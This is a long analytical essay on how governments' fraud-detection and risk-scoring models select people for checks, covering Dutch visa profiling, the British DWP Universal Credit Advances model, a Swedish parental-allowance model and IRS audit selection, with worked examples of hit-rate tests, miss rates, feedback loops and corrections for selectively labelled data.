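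The second defence is that a person always decides. The Dutch ministry describes its algorithm's impact as "minimal" because officers can never cite it as a ground for refusal. The British tribunal reasoned that the investigation, not the triage, determines what happens to a couple. Individuals benefit from getting a decision based on their own file, but the feedback loop remains because a later profile or model may use the record of that decision. The Dutch ministry monitors whether officers follow the recommended tracks too readily, but a decision that departs from the recommendation may still be wrong.

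Governments also argue that some nationalities break visa conditions more often. A Dutch appeal court ruled in February 2023 that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if nationality is relevant to making the right decision, the ministry told the Tweede Kamer. Governments that use this defence therefore need evidence that nationality is relevant.

The Dutch figures on Yemenis are the best evidence in these cases that nationality can carry real information about what visitors do. After receiving a short-stay visa, 2.02% of Yemenis applied for asylum, compared with 0.17% of other nationalities. These people had been admitted, so past refusals could not have created the difference by themselves. But about 98% of the Yemenis did not apply, and an asylum application is not fraud.

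Officers refused 55% of Syrian applicants, compared with 13% of applicants overall, according to a question from members of the Tweede Kamer (2023). The gap could reflect riskier applications, stricter officers or both, so refusal rates alone cannot show which applicants are riskier.

Terstegge and Hutter report that the ministry also tested profiles without nationality and found that they put risky applications in favourable groups and low-risk ones in unfavourable groups. If the ministry identified the risky applications partly from past refusals, the test would show that nationality helps to predict officers' decisions, a weaker claim than that it predicts overstaying.

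British records offer less evidence for testing the defence. The Home Office made no systematic attempt to compare the quality of visa decisions before and after it moved them into fewer centres, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*. Bolt, the Chief Inspector, also found that too many files, particularly at Croydon, lacked the documents that officers had relied on, so nobody could properly check those decisions again, even with the applicant's file.

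## What the success rate of targeted checks can show

Refusal rates cannot show whether applicants are risky or officers are strict. Economists have a test meant to distinguish the two. It compares each group's hit rate, the share of checks that find fraud, regardless of how many checks the group gets.

### Comparing hit rates between groups

Gary Becker, an American economist, proposed the test for mortgage lending. If a bank demands stronger finances from black applicants than from white ones, the black borrowers it accepts should default less often. Bias should have the opposite effect on the results of investigations. Suppose an agency checks people in one group when their risk of fraud reaches 20%, but people in another group when it reaches only 10%. Checks on the second group should succeed less often, because they include people with a lower risk of fraud. A lower success rate for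 one group therefore counts as evidence of bias against it, and equal success rates count as evidence of fairness, even if one group is checked far more often.

In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd applied the test to police searches. On an interstate highway in Maryland, 63% of the drivers police searched were black, although black drivers made up about 18% of the traffic. But police found drugs on 34% of the black drivers they searched and 32% of the white ones. Knowles, Persico and Todd concluded that the difference in searches came from police looking for drugs efficiently, not from prejudice against black drivers.

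The test's weakness is that a hit rate is an average over everyone checked, while bias concerns the lowest level of suspicion at which an agency will check someone. An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how far these can diverge.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 people, 25% fraudulent | 200 people, 55% fraudulent |
| Medium risk | 250 people, 10% fraudulent | 400 people, 10% fraudulent |
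| No risk | 250 people | 400 people |
| Total frauds | 150 | 150 |

If the agency checks everyone whose risk is above 20%, its hit rate is 25% in group A and 55% in group B. The test would suggest bias against A, although the agency used the same threshold for both groups. Now suppose the agency also checks medium-risk people in B, but not in A. It finds 150 frauds among the 600 people it checks in B, a hit rate of 25%, the same as in A. The test would now suggest no bias, although the agency treats people with the same 10% risk differently depending on their group. Both groups have a base rate of 15%, so the test's wrong results come entirely from how risk is spread within each group.

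Knowles, Persico and Todd had an answer to this problem. If police search one type of driver more often because that type carries more drugs, those drivers should respond by carrying less. Eventually every type of driver that police search would be equally likely to carry drugs, and the average success rate would equal the success rate of searches made on the weakest suspicion. Benefit claimants seem unlikely to respond this way, because they would have to know what makes a check more likely, and agencies keep that secret. In the American tax credit study, the people most likely to be audited also responded least to audits.

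### Why a hit rate cannot reveal the miss rate

The share of fraud an agency catches equals the share of people it flags, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the base rate, and the miss rate is the remainder. An agency that checks only A's high-risk people flags 50% of the group with a hit rate of 25%. The base rate is 15%, so it catches 83% of A's frauds and misses 17%. The agency that is harsher on B flags 60% of that group, also with a hit rate of 25%, and misses none. An agency cannot work out the base rate from flagged cases alone, as in the example of the 10,000 claims.

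The formula also shows that a model can do much better than random selection and still miss most fraud. A model that is "three times better than random" has a hit rate three times the base rate. If it flags 1% of claims, it catches 3% of the fraud and misses 97%.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

Britain's model for Universal Credit advances suits these tests well because DWP reviews some requests that the model did not flag. An advance is a loan that tides a new claimant over until the first benefit payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of them in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion.

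DWP employees review flagged requests mixed with a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, according to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Employees see no risk score and do not know whether the model selected a request, so they cannot scrutinize the flagged ones more closely. The Dutch benefits study had no such low-risk group.

The definition of success is weaker than this design. DWP counts a flag as a "correct referral" if the employee refused the payment. The same assessment describes such requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent", but a refused claimant can apply for another advance, and the refusal does not determine whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit. If employees sometimes refuse a payment because the claimant cannot produce a document, those refusals count as fraud in the hit rate. Blind review would not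 prevent such refusals from being more common in one group.

Past decisions also shape the model. It learns from "historic Advances outcome data", according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 entry in the government's public register of algorithms. An earlier version learned from claims that a fraud investigator had already judged, and DWP's data protection assessment listed bias and mistakes in such data as a risk. Training on the blind low-risk cases as well would weaken any feedback loop, but DWP withholds the description of its training data.

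For the year to March 2025, the fairness assessment compares groups by how often the model flagged them and how often employees refused the flagged requests. On both measures, the comparison group has a value of 1.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
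| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The hit-rate test shows no bias against non-UK nationals, since chance could explain the gap between 0.97 and 1. But the model flags their requests 2.27 times as often as those of UK nationals, and about the same share of flags are wrong in both groups, so their requests are also about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. To learn whether this difference reflects a real difference in fraud, DWP would need to compare the groups' base rates, using the blind low-risk sample as well as the flagged requests, but its assessment does not break that sample down by nationality.

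The results for people aged 55 to 65 look worse. The model flags them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags are correct just over half as often. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", although a cluster of people with scores just above the threshold could in principle produce both figures. The figures for people aged 66 and over are the most extreme, but they are also the least reliable because this group made up only 0.1% of the data. People this age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from tax credits, and a model trained on few such cases could easily score them wrongly.

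DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the age or nationality on a fraudulent request may not belong to the person who made it. This is a good reason not to read the table as a ranking of groups by dishonesty, but it doesn't help an honest 60-year-old whose request resembles the fraudulent ones.

DWP judges the table by a different rule from the hit-rate test, and the two sometimes give opposite results. DWP treats a result as good if a group's two figures move in the same direction. Couples pass because both of their figures are below 1. Yet if employees refused 40 of every 100 flagged single claimants, they would refuse only about 10 of every 100 flagged couples. With equal numbers of requests, for every 60 wrong flags for single claimants, there would be 75 for couples. The hit-rate test would identify couples as a group the model treats too harshly, while DWP's rule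 marks non-UK nationals for further attention.

An earlier internal DWP analysis had also found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. For the 2025 assessment, age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its questions about the others.

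The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, asked DWP about nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, after DWP satisfied it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Other inputs can still produce differences by nationality, as they did in the Home Office's marriage model.

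### The claim of being 2.9 times as effective

DWP says the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random comparison sample. DWP built that sample by combining low-risk requests "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. If this means half and half, with each case counting once, the figure is impossible. If employees refused 30% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones, they would refuse 15% of the comparison sample, and the model would be exactly twice as effective. Any refusals in the low-risk half would bring the ratio below two.

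Weights could explain the higher figure. If low-risk requests make up 97% of all requests, DWP could give them 97% of the weight in the comparison. Or DWP may have compared the flagged requests with the low-risk half alone. "Equal proportions" may also mean the same fraction of each group, such as one in every 500 high-risk requests and one in every 500 low-risk ones, in which case the sample would mirror all requests and need no weights. DWP mentions no weights in the assessment, and in the register entry it says only that the sample is "stratified", so its description fits more than one calculation.

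All three explanations imply that employees refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones. If they refused 30% of high-risk requests, for example, they would refuse about 10% of low-risk ones. Across £0.8 billion of advances, that would be roughly £80 million a year, more than the £60 million that DWP gives as its highest estimate of fraud and error in advances. So either the hit rate is well below 30%, or employees refuse many requests that are not fraudulent. DWP could settle this by publishing the hit rate, but the assessment contains only ratios.

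DWP also withholds the number of requests the model flags, but the age figures limit how high it can be. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, so even if it flagged everyone in the older group, it flagged at most about 2% of the younger one, and so at most 5.7% of people aged 55 to 65. The 35-to-44 group is the largest, but even if the 55-to-65 group were just as large and hardly anyone else applied, the model would have flagged less than 4% of all requests. At 2.9 times the base rate, it would catch less than 12% of the requests that employees would refuse. Other controls may catch some of the rest.

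### Savings, retraining and a second model

Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told members of parliament in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees refused. That is at most about £1.6 million a year. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP, when asked, did not say whether this exceeds what it has spent on the model.

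DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, and a count of direct savings would miss any fraud the model deterred. But the evidence for this fall is thin. Schofield put advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish that fraud fell between those years. DWP infers these figures from its wider fraud statistics because it has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. With suitable weights, the blind sample could provide a direct estimate of how many requests employees would refuse.

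In July 2025 DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. In April 2026, according to Trendall, details of the changes were still to come in an "effectiveness assessment". The Public Accounts Committee published DWP's letter about that assessment, dated 10 July 2026, on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Retraining could bring the relative hit rates closer together without making the miss rates more equal, so the retrained model needs to be tested for both.

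DWP has meanwhile moved towards using models on benefits it is already paying. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a Universal Credit claimant is getting the right amount, which can reveal an underpayment as well as an error or fraud. DWP uses automation to choose people for these reviews and expects to review more than two million claimants by the end of the decade, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. One man told the campaign group that DWP's demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain".

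The model that DWP was testing in November 2026 is meant to help select these reviews. IBTimes UK reported that researchers had warned it could disadvantage some claimants. DWP had already piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) found this through freedom of information requests.

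DWP judges the reviews largely by their financial return. Schofield told MPs that DWP planned to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the reviews and that they were saving £3 billion to £4 billion, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). Schofield later corrected part of the evidence on expected returns. Even a high return would not show that a model was good at selecting cases, because random reviews would also find many overpayments. If the new model's reviews found an overpayment in 21% of cases, the rate in DWP's annual random sample, the model would be no better than random selection at finding them.

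### Sweden's random checks

In Sweden, outsiders could compare a model's selections with random checks group by group. The Social Insurance Agency used the model to choose which applicants for temporary parental allowance to investigate. The allowance pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* analyses investigations of 6,129 applicants from 2017. The agency chose 1,047 of them at random, and its model chose the other 5,082. Lighthouse obtained the data from the agency's supervisory body, ISF, after the agency refused to release the same dataset. ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment.

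The investigations recorded whether an application contained a mistake, intentional or not, so a "hit" here means any mistake.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of selection | Relative chance of selection without a mistake | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
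| Below median income | Above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The model selected women about one and a half times as often as men, although the random checks showed that women did not make more mistakes. If the true mistake rates were equal, the model caught about 1.4 times as large a share of women's mistakes as of men's, even though the hit rates for the two groups differ by only 7%. The sample of 1,047 leaves some uncertainty. If about 20% of applications contained mistakes, chance could shift the measured gap between women and men by about five percentage points either way. A true gap large enough to match the model's selections would be nearly eight points, so the sample would probably have revealed it.

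For people with a foreign background, the hit-rate test and the rate of wrong selections suggest nearly opposite conclusions. Their hit rate was higher, which on Becker's logic suggests that the agency should have checked them more. Yet people with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be selected as their counterparts with a Swedish background. Both results are correct. When groups make mistakes at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot give them both equal hit rates and equal rates of wrong selection. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model more often missed mistakes by people with a Swedish background, which nobody could have calculated without the random checks.

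The model probably missed most mistakes, whatever its hit rate. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. If that rate held for the 977,730 applicants in 2017, about 197,000 of them had made a mistake. Even if all 5,082 people the model selected had made one, it would have missed 97% of the applicants who did.

The agency also assumed that any application with two or more wrong days was fraudulent, without investigating intent. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but with a cutoff of four days the share would be just over 6%. When asked why it had chosen two days, the agency said that explaining would help fraudsters.

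After ISF's criticism, the agency designed its own two-step fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares a group's share of selections with its share of detected mistakes and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. When Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through both steps, only people with higher education failed the first, and every group passed the second.

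The second step is a lenient test of hit rates. Women were 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected by the model, so they made up about 66% of its selections, compared with about 56% of the random sample. They would have failed the test only if their hit rate had been at least about a third lower than men's. However, women never reach this step, because their overrepresentation passes the first one.

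The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It would not explain why it needs an equal treatment procedure if an investigation is no disadvantage, and it confirmed that it uses the procedure but withheld the results. The agency also said that its models are more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, but a model can be more accurate overall and still direct most of the unnecessary investigations at one group. The agency refused to release data for later years, so the pattern from 2017 may since have changed.

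## What random tax audits reveal about targeted ones

The Swedish data included about 1,000 random checks. In the early 2010s the IRS, the American tax authority, made more than ten times as many every year. That is enough for researchers to estimate how the agency's targeted audits differ from a random sample and whom it would have audited under other rules.

These random audits form the National Research Program (NRP), a stratified random sample. The IRS divides tax returns into groups and draws from each at a known rate, so inverse-probability weighting can make the sample represent all taxpayers. Examiners check each sampled return almost line by line. All other audits are "operational", meaning the IRS chooses them by rules, risk scores or examiners' judgement, and many cover only a few items on the return. The NRP supplied about 2% of the audited returns for 2014 (Elzayn, Smith and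 colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*).

### A score that learns only from random audits

The discriminant function (DIF), one of the IRS's main risk scores, predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax on a return significantly. The IRS calculates it separately for classes of returns with similar income or assets, and staff screen the top-scoring returns before an audit begins. The agency develops the DIF formulas only from NRP audits, according to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

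This breaks the feedback loop for DIF. If the score ranks restaurant owners highly and the IRS audits more of them, those audits add nothing to the data used to build the next DIF formula. Results from operational audits only help the IRS decide which class's formula to update next.

Random audits are expensive, however, so the data can become outdated. The IRS once ran a random survey of about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years, according to Erard in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*. It then relied on a survey of 1988 returns for 14 years, according to Bennett in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program’s Reporting Compliance Study*. A score trained on those returns avoided the feedback loop, but the data had no examples of kinds of evasion that appeared later.

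NRP examiners also miss some errors, so the IRS adds an allowance for these when it estimates how much income tax individuals underreport. The allowance raises the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office. By that estimate, examiners find only about half of the underreported tax.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS also use operational results. It examined 3,430 returns that revenue agents had audited because of their DIF scores, and divided the returns in each of 11 classes into four bands by score. In seven classes, the highest-scoring band did not yield the most extra tax per return. The IRS rejected the recommendation. It replied that NRP audits supported its models, that it had since updated ten of the 11 formulas, and that TIGTA had looked only at returns in the top 2% to 3% of scores.

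The IRS had the stronger case. DIF, its score for selecting returns to audit, predicts the chance of a significant change rather than its size, and comparing top-scoring returns with one another reveals little about how they differ from other returns. One of the classes contained only 25 returns. Adding results from targeted audits without correcting for how those returns were chosen would also have let past selections shape the score.

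TIGTA's figures also show that a hit rate can mislead. The IRS tracks the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax as it was. In fiscal year 2016 this was 13% for revenue agents' random NRP audits and 12% for their DIF audits. These similar rates understate DIF's advantage in selecting returns, because NRP examiners check nearly everything and so have more chances to find some error. The amounts differed far more. NRP audits brought in $6,882 per return, compared with $33,771 in a category that consisted mostly of DIF audits.

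### Estimating audit rates by race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race. To compare audit rates by race, Elzayn and colleagues used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Their data covered 148 million returns for 2014, 780,000 operational audits of those returns and nearly 72,000 NRP audits from 2010 to 2014.

The method starts with the share of Black people in the population and updates it for each clue:

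P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Doing the same calculation for non-Black people allows the result to be converted into a probability. The formula assumes that names and places are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. The team therefore tested its estimates on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose voter records stated their race, and the estimates were reasonably accurate.

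The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a return with a 70% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of someone else's. This tends to understate the gap. Suppose that, among taxpayers with a 50% probability of being Black, the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. The method would assign both groups a rate of 1.5%.

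The second method fits a straight line to audit rates at different estimated probabilities and takes the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap if people with a higher estimated probability face more audits than others of their own race, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. The North Carolina records confirmed that both methods' errors were in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

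By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

About a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, the credit that tops up low wages, and the IRS audits claimants more often. Another 70% to 73% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Deliberate discrimination by examiners is an unlikely cause, since the IRS selects most of these returns automatically and without data on race. About three quarters of the audited EITC returns came through the Dependent Database, a program that applies rules and risk scores, partly to check whether claimants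 are entitled to claim a child.

### Changing what the model predicts

The operational audits could not show whether Black claimants were audited more because they underreported more tax, since those audits covered only people the IRS had already selected. Elzayn and colleagues instead used the random audits, where examiners' findings were available for every return. They ranked the EITC returns in the NRP sample by different rules and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants.

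Two of the rules used the examiners' findings, as if the IRS could know them in advance. The other two used models that predicted the findings from information available before an audit. The audit rates below are based on the first of the two methods for estimating race.

| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
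| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Most underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

People who owe no tax can still receive a payment from a refundable credit such as the EITC. The simulated rule selected Black claimants more often when it targeted overclaimed refundable credits than when it targeted underreported tax of any kind. Targeting all underreported tax also found more money.

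The reversal occurs because pursuing each goal uncovers different kinds of error. Examiners disallowed at least one child on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute, because the credits' eligibility rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Such an error can be costly, but the credits are capped, and the EITC paid at most $6,143 in 2014.

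Unreported income has no such limit. Some self-employed people have high incomes but report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. About 0.21% of non-Black claimants were among the top 1% of those who underreported business income, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants. Ranking returns by total unpaid tax puts these people first, because it counts everything they owe rather than only the credits they wrongly claimed.

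None of these simulated rules contains a feedback loop. The model that predicts overclaimed credits was trained only on random audits, yet it nearly reproduced the actual audit rates. Even with perfect information about who had overclaimed, the credit rule selected Black claimants for audit almost twice as often as others. The choice of what to predict can therefore matter more than a feedback loop. An agency could solve its selective-labels problem completely and still produce much of this disparity if it kept targeting overclaimed credits.

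The simulation cannot rule out a loop in the real system, because the IRS keeps that system's details confidential. Elzayn and colleagues infer the system's goal from public documents and from how closely their credit model matches actual selections. The known-overclaims rule produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in reality, so the goal explains only part of the gap. Uneven prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

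### When an unanswered letter counts as a finding

The IRS conducts most audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not send proof in time. In the EITC audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, many of the recorded errors were therefore cases where the taxpayer did not respond.

People fail to respond to postal audits for many reasons. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that about 40% of people who get a postal audit respond neither to the audit notices nor to the formal demand that follows. They also cite a survey in which most people who had a postal audit said they had not been audited. Some of those who did not respond may have recognised that they could not prove their claim, while others may never have understood the letter.

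According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the IRS nevertheless counts these "default" audits as successes when it calculates the no-change rate. For example, in each of two hypothetical groups, half of those who reply have made a wrong claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit letters | 100 | 100 |
| No reply | 40 | 10 |
| Reply, claim wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Reply, claim right | 30 | 45 |
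| Hit rate, counting silence as error | 70% | 55% |
| Hit rate among replies | 50% | 50% |

An agency that counted unanswered audits as successes would conclude that audits of group A worked better, and might plan more of them. This could create a loop even if the risk score was never updated with the results. GAO found that the IRS division responsible for these audits used past results to plan new ones. It warned that the division might favour the kinds of returns where audits had ended with no reply rather than a proven error, though it did not measure the extent of this.

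IRS officials told GAO that, according to their own research, Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond to audits, so the risk is greater for them. Unanswered audits also cost the IRS least, so a manager who judged audits by cost or hit rate would have reason to prefer them.

GAO recommended calculating the no-change rate without default audits, and the IRS agreed. This would remove the false difference between the groups in the example, but it would not show which of the taxpayers who did not respond were entitled to the credit. To learn that, the IRS would have to reach a random sample of them another way, such as by phone or in person.

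### Probability, amount and cost

Whether a model predicts the likelihood of an error or its size can also shift audits between income groups. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $500, and a postal audit would cost $20. Another has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000, and an audit would cost $600.

A classification model, which predicts whether there is an error, ranks the first taxpayer higher. A regression model, which predicts the amount, ranks the second higher because the expected amount is $6,000, compared with $450 for the first. But the first audit brings in $22.50 per dollar spent and the second only $10, so an agency that wants the best return on its costs would choose the first taxpayer.

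Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) simulated selection rules on the NRP audits in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. Their classifiers predicted whether a taxpayer had understated the tax by at least $200. More flexible classifiers were more accurate than simple ones, but moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Regression models moved audits towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. When the team chose audits purely for their return on cost, nearly all fell on low-income taxpayers, even with a regression model's predictions.

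The researchers also tried standard fairness methods, which equalise certain error rates between groups. These narrowed some differences between income groups but greatly reduced revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income reduced revenue by much less. The case for auditing high earners may be stronger than these simulations suggest, because NRP examiners miss some of the evasion at the top.

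The racial gap depended more on the kind of underreporting being targeted than on the choice between classification and regression. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice caused the gap when both methods were used to detect overclaimed credits, so switching from classification to regression would not necessarily narrow it.

### The IRS's reasons

IRS officials told GAO that they audit EITC claimants so often because these audits are narrow and quick, which lets the agency do more of them, and because the credit has a high rate of improper payments, which federal law requires the agency to plan to reduce. The rate is around 25% by the estimates that Elzayn and colleagues cite. In 1997, Congress and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. The IRS can also hold back a refund until the audit ends, so it doesn't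 have to recover the money later.

Cost is a serious argument against targeting all underreported tax. An EITC audit costs about $23 in examiners' time, or $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting all underreported tax would raise the share of such returns among EITC audits from 3% to 93%, making the average audit roughly ten times as expensive. But in their simulation, each audit would also find about $4,200 more in underreported tax, for roughly $310 in extra cost.

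The IRS might not collect all of that money, and it may not have enough examiners with the skills to audit businesses. It would probably have to do fewer EITC audits at first. But Congress does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting, as Elzayn and colleagues point out. A dollar of unreported tax also costs the Treasury as much as a dollar of overclaimed credit.

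Comparing costs per audit also leaves out how audits change the tax people report afterwards. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed people the IRS had audited with similar people it had not. Face-to-face audits that began before the next tax return was due raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years. Equally early postal audits lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. Postal audits that began later raised it by 26%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

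### Changes since 2023

In September 2023 the IRS announced it would focus more on high earners, partnerships and large corporations, and would improve its EITC audits. In its own research, the IRS had already confirmed the racial disparity and identified outdated models as a possible cause. GAO found that the IRS had not updated some of the Dependent Database's risk scores since 2001. The IRS was piloting a new scoring model and judging it by the revenue its audits raised, which reflects the amount of underreporting more closely than the no-change rate does.

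Some of the agency's newer AI models do not use audit results. They learn the usual relationships between entries on current returns and flag the returns that do not fit, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The choice of past audits therefore cannot bias these models through audit results, but the unusual returns they flag may be correct. The IRS had no process for checking whether these models worked better than its older methods.

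TIGTA again urged the IRS to feed audit results into its models, and this time the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. If the IRS doesn't correct for how it chose those audits, it could create the kind of feedback loop that DIF avoids.

The IRS has also begun using AI to choose the NRP sample. This could make the sample more informative without biasing it, as long as every return keeps a known chance of selection. In 2024 GAO reported that the IRS had not finished documenting key components and technical specifications of the sampling models.

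Staff cuts are a more immediate threat to the data. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and although it hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, its headcount had barely changed by October, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Officials warned in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fewer audits would leave too few results to train new models reliably or retrain old ones. They also said the IRS might not deploy one model for ranking returns because it might have nobody to conduct the audits.

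The IRS is still expanding its use of AI. In June 2025 it had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection, 18 of them in operation. By September 2026 it had hundreds of AI uses of all kinds and had not yet assessed the risks of some (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). In November an official said that the IRS was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other models had flagged the returns (Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”*, 2026). If the agent mainly gathers evidence that supports the flag, more false suspicions could enter the records as fraud.

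## Correcting the data without new checks

Statisticians have devised several ways to correct an agency's old findings when it cannot afford more audits. Each fills in missing information with an assumption, either about how cases came to be investigated or about the cases nobody investigated. The agency usually cannot test that assumption using the old findings.

### An inflated fraud share

Rotterdam's model gave ordinary recipients scores that were too high, because about 50% of its training cases were violations, against about 21% in a random sample. The standard correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

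corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a violation in reality ÷ odds of a violation in the training data)

A score of 0.60 gives odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. The true odds of a violation are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.27, while the odds in the training data are 1. Multiplying 1.5 by the ratio of the true odds to the training odds gives corrected odds of about 0.40, which is a probability of about 0.29. An agency that investigates everyone who scores above 0.50 would flag this person before the correction but not after it, although the correction doesn't change how people are ranked.

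The calculation needs the true share of violations, which has to come from outside the training data, and the result is only as accurate as that number. The same score would become 0.40 with the 31% rate from one of Rotterdam's two random samples, or 0.22 with the 16% rate from the other.

The correction also assumes that selection depended on the label alone, so that violators were overrepresented by the same multiple in every group. Suppose instead that people living alone entered the data only through random checks. A score of 0.60 could already be right for them, and the correction would wrongly halve it.

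### Weighting the cases already checked

If selection depended on characteristics that the agency recorded, inverse-probability weighting can correct for it. Unless the agency chose cases at random, it first has to use its records to estimate each person's chance of being checked.

Suppose an office has 1,000 self-employed claimants, 1,000 employees and 1,000 carers. It investigated 200 of the self-employed and found 40 frauds, investigated 20 employees and found 2, and never investigated a carer. The office weights each case by one divided by the share of that group it investigated. Each self-employed case therefore counts as 5 and each employee case as 50, which gives estimates of 200 frauds among the self-employed and 100 among employees. One more or one fewer fraud among the 20 employees would have changed the employee estimate by 50. For carers the weight would be one divided by zero,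 and the office has no findings to apply it to, so its records are consistent with any number of frauds among them from 0 to 1,000.

This problem is worst when an agency uses a strict risk threshold, because it then checks everyone above the threshold and no one below it. This method therefore helps an agency less the more closely the agency follows its model. Chang and Wiens raise the same difficulty with medical tests that doctors order by threshold.

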